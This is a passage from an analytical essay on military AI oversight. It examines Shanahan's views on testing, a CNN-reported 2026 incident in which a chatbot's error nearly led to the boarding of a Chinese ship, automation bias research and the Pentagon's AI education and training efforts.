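None of this can prove that a system is safe in every situation. If a system's true failure rate is *p*, its chance of getting through *n* independent trials without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance at 5 percent gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, which statisticians use as a rule of thumb for systems that have never failed in testing. So 3,000 trials without a failure support 95 percent confidence that the system fails less than once in 1,000 uses, but only if the trials resemble real conditions. Strictly, a major update starts the count again. Shanahan says that the standard of reliability for nuclear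 operations is "absolute," which no number of trials can establish. This is a good reason for the limits and bans in his nuclear article. It also means that testing alone cannot meet the standard in his lifecycle paper, which is roughly to prove rather than assume.

Josh Wallin, a researcher at CNAS, describes test pilots who switched off a dogfighting AI built by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. They knew that a machine was in control, could see what it was doing and had a way to stop it. Shanahan wants operators to exercise this kind of judgment. The pilots' trust was well calibrated if the AI was about to make a dangerous maneuver, but if it was flying well, they trusted it too little. Testers could often find out by running the same situation in a simulator, and would then know whether to give pilots more practice or a clearer display, or to do more engineering on the AI.

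### The false report about a Chinese ship

People in a real operation had much less information to work with in the spring of 2026. In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, published by CNN that September, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed that an intelligence report had circulated across the US military during the war with Iran. It wrongly stated that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons program.

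*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) is the fullest summary of CNN's findings. An analyst at Special Operations Command asked an AI chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report. Military aircraft took off, and armed personnel prepared to board the ship.

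Officials stopped the operation after they looked more closely at the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's mistake. One of CNN's sources said the episode "almost started a war." The accounts don't name the officials, give their organization or explain what prompted them to look, so it is unclear whether a required check worked or somebody became suspicious.

The evidence comes from four anonymous people who spoke to CNN. Other accounts, such as The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026), repeat CNN's reporting without independently confirming it. Feng's *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (2026), published in the Chinese state-run Global Times, reports that CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system.

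If CNN's account is right, the incident closely resembles the danger Shanahan had described in September 2025. A general-purpose tool outside the nuclear system produced an error about nuclear material, and the error reached people who were preparing to act. The analyst seems to have made an error of commission. The officers who received the report, however, may have given it the trust that such reports normally deserve, because Schuler writes that its familiar format apparently made the analysis look conventional. It is unclear from these accounts whether the report disclosed the use of AI. A clear notice might have prompted someone to check the manifest before the aircraft left.

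CNN also found no single standard across the military and intelligence agencies for verifying AI-generated information, a procedural gap that better models would not close. Human review did prevent the boarding, which supports Shanahan's insistence on keeping people involved. But reviewers caught the error very late, and this one case does not show how many other errors people missed.

### Is a human in the loop enough?

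Kahn (2025) argues in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* that placing a person in front of a machine creates a false sense of security. The person may defer to the machine or interfere with something it does better. In her example, the Navy tells F/A-18 pilots to keep their hands off the control stick during catapult launches from aircraft carriers, because the flight computer sets the correct angle and manual corrections make a crash more likely. The pilot monitors the launch and remains responsible for the aircraft without controlling it.

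Shanahan can accept nearly all of this. His standard depends on what operators know about the system and whether they can intervene usefully, so a person who merely clicks "approve" would not satisfy it. The catapult launch meets his conditions unusually well because it is a brief, narrow task that crews have repeated many times, and the pilots know exactly when to leave the computer alone. Choosing targets in a city has none of those advantages. Kahn recommends testing, training, doctrine and clear responsibility, which are close to Shanahan's remedies.

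Kahn and Shanahan could still disagree about a machine that had proved better than people at making a grave decision. Kahn's example implies that the person should then leave the decision to the machine. Shanahan would not allow this for a nuclear launch, however good the machine was, because he regards that decision as a human responsibility. His position is moral, so evidence about reliability can't settle the disagreement.

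Anthony Pfaff, a military ethicist at the US Army War College, objects that reliability is too narrow a basis for trust. Lee and See's account helps to explain why. They say people base trust in a machine on its performance, how it works and the purpose its designers built it for. A targeting program might identify every vehicle correctly and still rank them by a rule that gives civilian deaths too little weight. Its identification test scores would be excellent, but a commander would be wrong to trust its recommendations.

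Shanahan could reply that he asks for more than good scores. He wants lawyers and ethicists to raise concerns before development starts, and he wants commanders to understand how a system fails as well as how often. But he proposes to build operators' confidence mostly through exercises and trials, which chiefly measure performance. He also regards the difficulty of seeing inside these systems as persistent, so operators may never fully understand how the systems reach their results. To judge the ranking rule in that targeting program, a commander would need to know that the rule exists, who chose it and how to get it changed.

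## AI education for commanders and the force

Commanders can question a hidden rule in their software only if they know such rules exist. As head of the JAIC, Shanahan told the Naval War College that the country needed far more national security professionals who understood what AI could do "or, equally important, what it cannot do," according to AFCEA's *Navy Students Told to Plunge Into Artificial Intelligence*. He also asked for people who could judge its effects on society, drawing on fields such as international relations and philosophy. He urged the students to work on an AI project themselves because he had found a "chasm" between talking about AI and doing it.

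In his 2023 testimony, Shanahan called for career-long AI education for civilian staff as well as everyone in uniform. He wanted more exchanges that place technology company experts in government and government staff in companies. He also wanted the Defense Department to track people with AI skills throughout their careers. Without tracking, the military could easily waste what it teaches. For example, a sergeant who had spent two years correcting Maven's labels might move to a job that doesn't involve AI while a nearby unit struggled with the same software.

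### Which risks a leader may accept

Shanahan told senators that future leaders "do not need to be technology experts" but must better understand AI's strengths, limits, benefits, costs and risks. He was arguing that the Pentagon avoids risk too much, so he wants education to make leaders bolder as well as more careful. He thinks managing risk depends partly on "knowing who can accept what risks (and at what level)."

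For example, a squadron commander might reasonably accept maintenance software that sometimes grounds a healthy helicopter, since the result is a wasted inspection. The same officer probably shouldn't have the authority to accept a new targeting program that tends to mistake buses for trucks. Both decisions require knowing what mistakes the software makes, how often, and who would suffer, but not how to build a neural network.

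### The 2020 education strategy

Congress had asked for a plan to educate service members in relevant jobs. The Pentagon expanded it to cover all military and civilian personnel, and the JAIC produced the *DoD AI Education Strategy* in September 2020. The strategy divides the workforce into six groups. Shanahan calls it "an excellent framework," though he had led the organization that produced it.

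| Group | Members | What they should learn to do |
|---|---|---|
| Lead AI | Generals, admirals and senior executives | Set a direction, recognize possible uses and decide how to use AI ethically |
| Drive AI | Managers who buy or oversee AI | Choose projects, assemble teams and lead the work |
| Create AI | Researchers, engineers, data scientists and testers | Build, test and deploy systems |
| Embed AI | Technicians working alongside users | Collect data and fix problems in the field |
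| Facilitate AI | Interface designers and people who represent users | Turn users' needs into usable tools |
| Employ AI | Everyone else who uses AI, the majority of the workforce | Interpret outputs, spot questionable ones and request new tools |

The curriculum covers eight subjects, including basic concepts, data management, statistics and responsible AI, and each group studies them to a different depth. The JAIC put senior leaders and the teams building AI first. Most users would learn an AI tool's strengths and limits only once they received it. This saved money and meant people would learn about a system when they needed to.

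The strategy is weakest on what leaders need to know. It says they should "be inspired by AI and able to inspire the organization," draw up a plan and make good use of expert staff, but it lists spotting questionable outputs as a duty of ordinary users. Its example of a leader in a command role is the head of Central Command, the post Admiral Cooper held during the Iran war. Shanahan's testimony sets a higher standard for someone in that job.

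The Pentagon planned to start in October 2020 by training 84 people who buy AI systems and write the requirements for them. It would run more pilot courses the following year and expand them from 2022. JAIC's *Education & Training* page later described a common curriculum for students from different commands.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the Pentagon could not fully identify its AI workforce or the jobs that required AI skills. The Pentagon had made no one responsible for finishing this work and had set no deadline. It later promised to label the relevant jobs in its personnel systems by September 2026 but said it needed more money. In *DoW Digital Workforce*, the Chief Digital and AI Office set a goal of labeling half the force in 2025. As of September 2025, GAO had received no further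 information and still listed its recommendations as open.

### A tester in every unit

In 2025 Shanahan pointed out that AI software may need updates within hours or days during a war, too quickly for a central test facility to check each one. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Military AI Will Mean Overhauling Test as Well as Tactics*, he tentatively suggested that someone in the unit could be qualified to test AI there. That person might wear a "special patch," like a graduate of Top Gun or the Air Force Weapons School.

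The idea fills a gap, and the Air Force Test Pilot School has already run a first course on testing AI with Stanford University. But a unit could do only limited testing in a few hours. Even 300 realistic trials without a failure would show only that the failure rate was probably below about 1 percent. Such testing would catch a badly broken update but not a rare, deadly fault. A tester who reports to the commander waiting for the update would also feel pressure to approve it, so the patch would need to come with the authority to reject updates.

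### Questioning an AI-ranked target list

Suppose software gives a commander a ranked list of 40 suspected missile launchers. The first item is a long vehicle beside a warehouse in a port. This case is invented, but the questions follow from Shanahan's criteria.

| Subject | The commander's question | The staff's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Which images and records put this vehicle first, and how old are they? | The image is from this morning, but the record calling the warehouse military is four years old |
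| Conditions | Has anyone tested this version in a place like this? | Testers used desert sites, and an update has arrived since |
| Known failures | What does it mistake for a launcher? | Mobile cranes, which are common in ports |
| Independent confirmation | Does a source the software didn't use agree? | A second report agrees, but its author relied on the same image |
| Ability to stop | Who can call off the strike, and until when? | The commander can, until the aircraft releases its weapon |
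| Authority | Who may accept the remaining risk? | A more senior officer, because there are homes nearby |

The vehicle may still be a launcher, but these answers are reason enough to send a drone for another look. The staff can find out about test conditions and known failures once, before the fighting starts, but they have to answer the other questions for each target. At five minutes per target, 40 targets would take one officer more than three hours. A commander handling hundreds of targets a day would have to rely on other people to ask the questions, which is a good argument for educating them as well as the generals.

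The question about testing would have been useful in early 2026. Defense One's *The real danger of military AI isn’t killer robots*, published that March, reports an Anthropic official's worry that the company had not validated Claude for compiling target lists. The article quotes no test results for that use.

### Does knowing about AI reduce over-reliance?

A large experiment suggests that a little knowledge can increase reliance on AI. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own military or an enemy's. Each person did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten more in which they had seven or ten seconds to identify an aircraft whose features were partly or fully hidden. In most of those ten rounds, an AI system or a human analyst then suggested an answer, and the person could change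 theirs. The researchers chose at random whether the suggestion was right. They also scored each person's AI background using a short quiz and questions about familiarity and experience.

People with the least AI background had a 20 percent chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance rose to 25 percent for people with some background and fell to 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn explain this as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, those who know a little overestimate their understanding, and those who know a lot have learned its limits.

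Switching is not necessarily a mistake, though, because the advice was often right. Horowitz and Kahn found that among people who had done poorly during practice, the share of switches that corrected an error, rather than introduced one, rose with AI background from about half to nearly 70 percent. This is better evidence for Shanahan's view than the switching rates are. But the experiment did not train anyone, and people who know a lot about AI may differ in other ways. There were also few experts, with only 25 people answering both quiz questions correctly.

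The closest evidence on officers comes from Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier experiment. In the easier rounds with AI advice, cadets switched to a wrong answer 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 9.0 percent for the civilians. Those figures include rounds in which the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were 8.3 percent for cadets and 18.2 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores.

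The cadets "rejected" correct AI advice in 44.4 percent of rounds, almost the same as the civilians' 45.1 percent. The number of rounds analyzed suggests that this measure includes people who kept an answer that already matched the AI's, so it probably exaggerates distrust. But too little trust can also be deadly. Kahn and colleagues point to the USS *Vincennes*, whose crew shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988 after rejecting their combat system's correct assessment that it was civilian.

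The cadets also responded to information about testing, as Shanahan would want. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser, human or AI, was described as extensively tested as when it was described as still in testing. The civilians made almost no distinction. In this experiment, however, the label did not indicate whether a particular answer was right. Officers could likewise mistake a certificate from a test range for assurance that a particular answer is right.

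The study cannot show that West Point's AI teaching caused the cadets' results. AI background did not significantly predict who followed wrong advice once the researchers accounted for which group people belonged to. The results could also reflect West Point's selection of students, its military training, or the release of ChatGPT between the civilian survey in 2022 and the cadet survey. Kahn and colleagues call for similar studies of sergeants, other services and officers later in their careers. Neither experiment ran a more direct test of Shanahan's proposal, which would assign serving officers at random to AI courses and measure their mistakes months later.

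### Training and use in 2026

The Pentagon has distributed AI much faster than it has introduced required training. GenAI.mil, its platform for commercial AI tools, opened in December 2025 with a military version of Google's Gemini. It is meant to reduce drudge work and had 1.5 million users by June, according to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026). CDAO reported that users deployed hundreds of thousands of AI agents on it in the first six months. The Pentagon announced military versions of ChatGPT and Grok on August 31, as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune. By late September, the platform had drawn more than 2 million users in one week, according to Graham's *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026).

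In May 2026 the Marine Corps ordered every Marine to take a basic AI course once, and gave new Marines 12 months to finish it. Officials said the course "emphasizes awareness rather than technical expertise" (DefenseScoop, 2026) and planned harder courses for the next fiscal year. The U.S. Air Force's *DAF launches plan to bolster AI workforce* describes a plan to give all personnel basic AI literacy and let AI experts advance without becoming managers. The Pentagon as a whole is further behind. Graham (2026) reported in *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel* that in December 2026, a year after GenAI.mil opened, officials were still creating "very basic" but required training.

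This differs from both the 2020 strategy, which scheduled users' training for when their tools arrived, and Shanahan's call for education throughout a career. A Marine who finished the course in May did so before ChatGPT and Grok were available on the platform. Horowitz and Kahn's results also suggest that teaching only awareness is risky, since a short course might make wary people overconfident. Nobody has shown that the Marine course does this, but the Marine Corps could check by testing people before and after the course.

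Experience with AI may also cause problems. Defense One describes research at the Wharton business school in which people using language models spent less and less time checking the results and even relied on answers they knew were wrong. It also cites a Princeton paper that found a popular chatbot made people more confident but brought them no closer to the truth. These studies raise concern about military judgment, but they do not measure how an officer's skills change over several years. Defense One found "scant evidence" that the Pentagon was monitoring AI's effects on users or taking steps to keep them sharp.

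Commanders also need experts to turn to. The Pentagon office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its 10 authorized positions as of February 2026, according to a GAO finding that Oliverio (2026) reported in October in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. Three people can do little to oversee a platform with 2 million users. The vacancies do not show that commanders lacked advice, however, because other offices and units also have AI specialists.

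### When experts make the same mistakes

Training may not be enough, because automation bias also affects people who know their jobs well. Michael Hay, an Army research psychologist writing for the Modern War Institute, describes NASA experiments in which some flight crews used electronic checklists with automated cues and others used paper. When the cues were wrong, the crews with electronic checklists followed them more often and talked to one another less before deciding.

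Hay also writes that a commander who trusts their own judgment and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can claim to have used the best tool available. An officer who fully understands automation bias could therefore still find it safer to agree with the AI.

Shanahan responds that education has to come with better interfaces, testing and exercises, and his testimony calls for all of them. This is partly persuasive. A better interface could, for instance, require officers to record their own judgment before it shows the AI's, so that they could not simply adopt its answer. But he does not say how to remove the career incentive to follow the AI's recommendations. Commanders would need to know that their superiors will examine how they used a recommendation, and that following it does not excuse failing to ask obvious questions.

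Exercises could be the best test of whether the training works. Hay wants the Army to study soldiers working with AI at its combat training centers, including when they are short of sleep. He also wants it to compare ways of presenting information, such as ranked lists and confidence scores. Units would practice without AI too, as they practice with maps and compasses in case GPS fails. That would help prepare them for the failures in Shanahan's "regression" scenario.

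Exercise planners could also plant false targets in an AI-ranked list and count how many the staff caught. They would need to repeat the test as the software improved, because officers may be less prepared for a mistake after a long run of correct targets. Research cited by Kahn and colleagues found that people make more automation bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varies.
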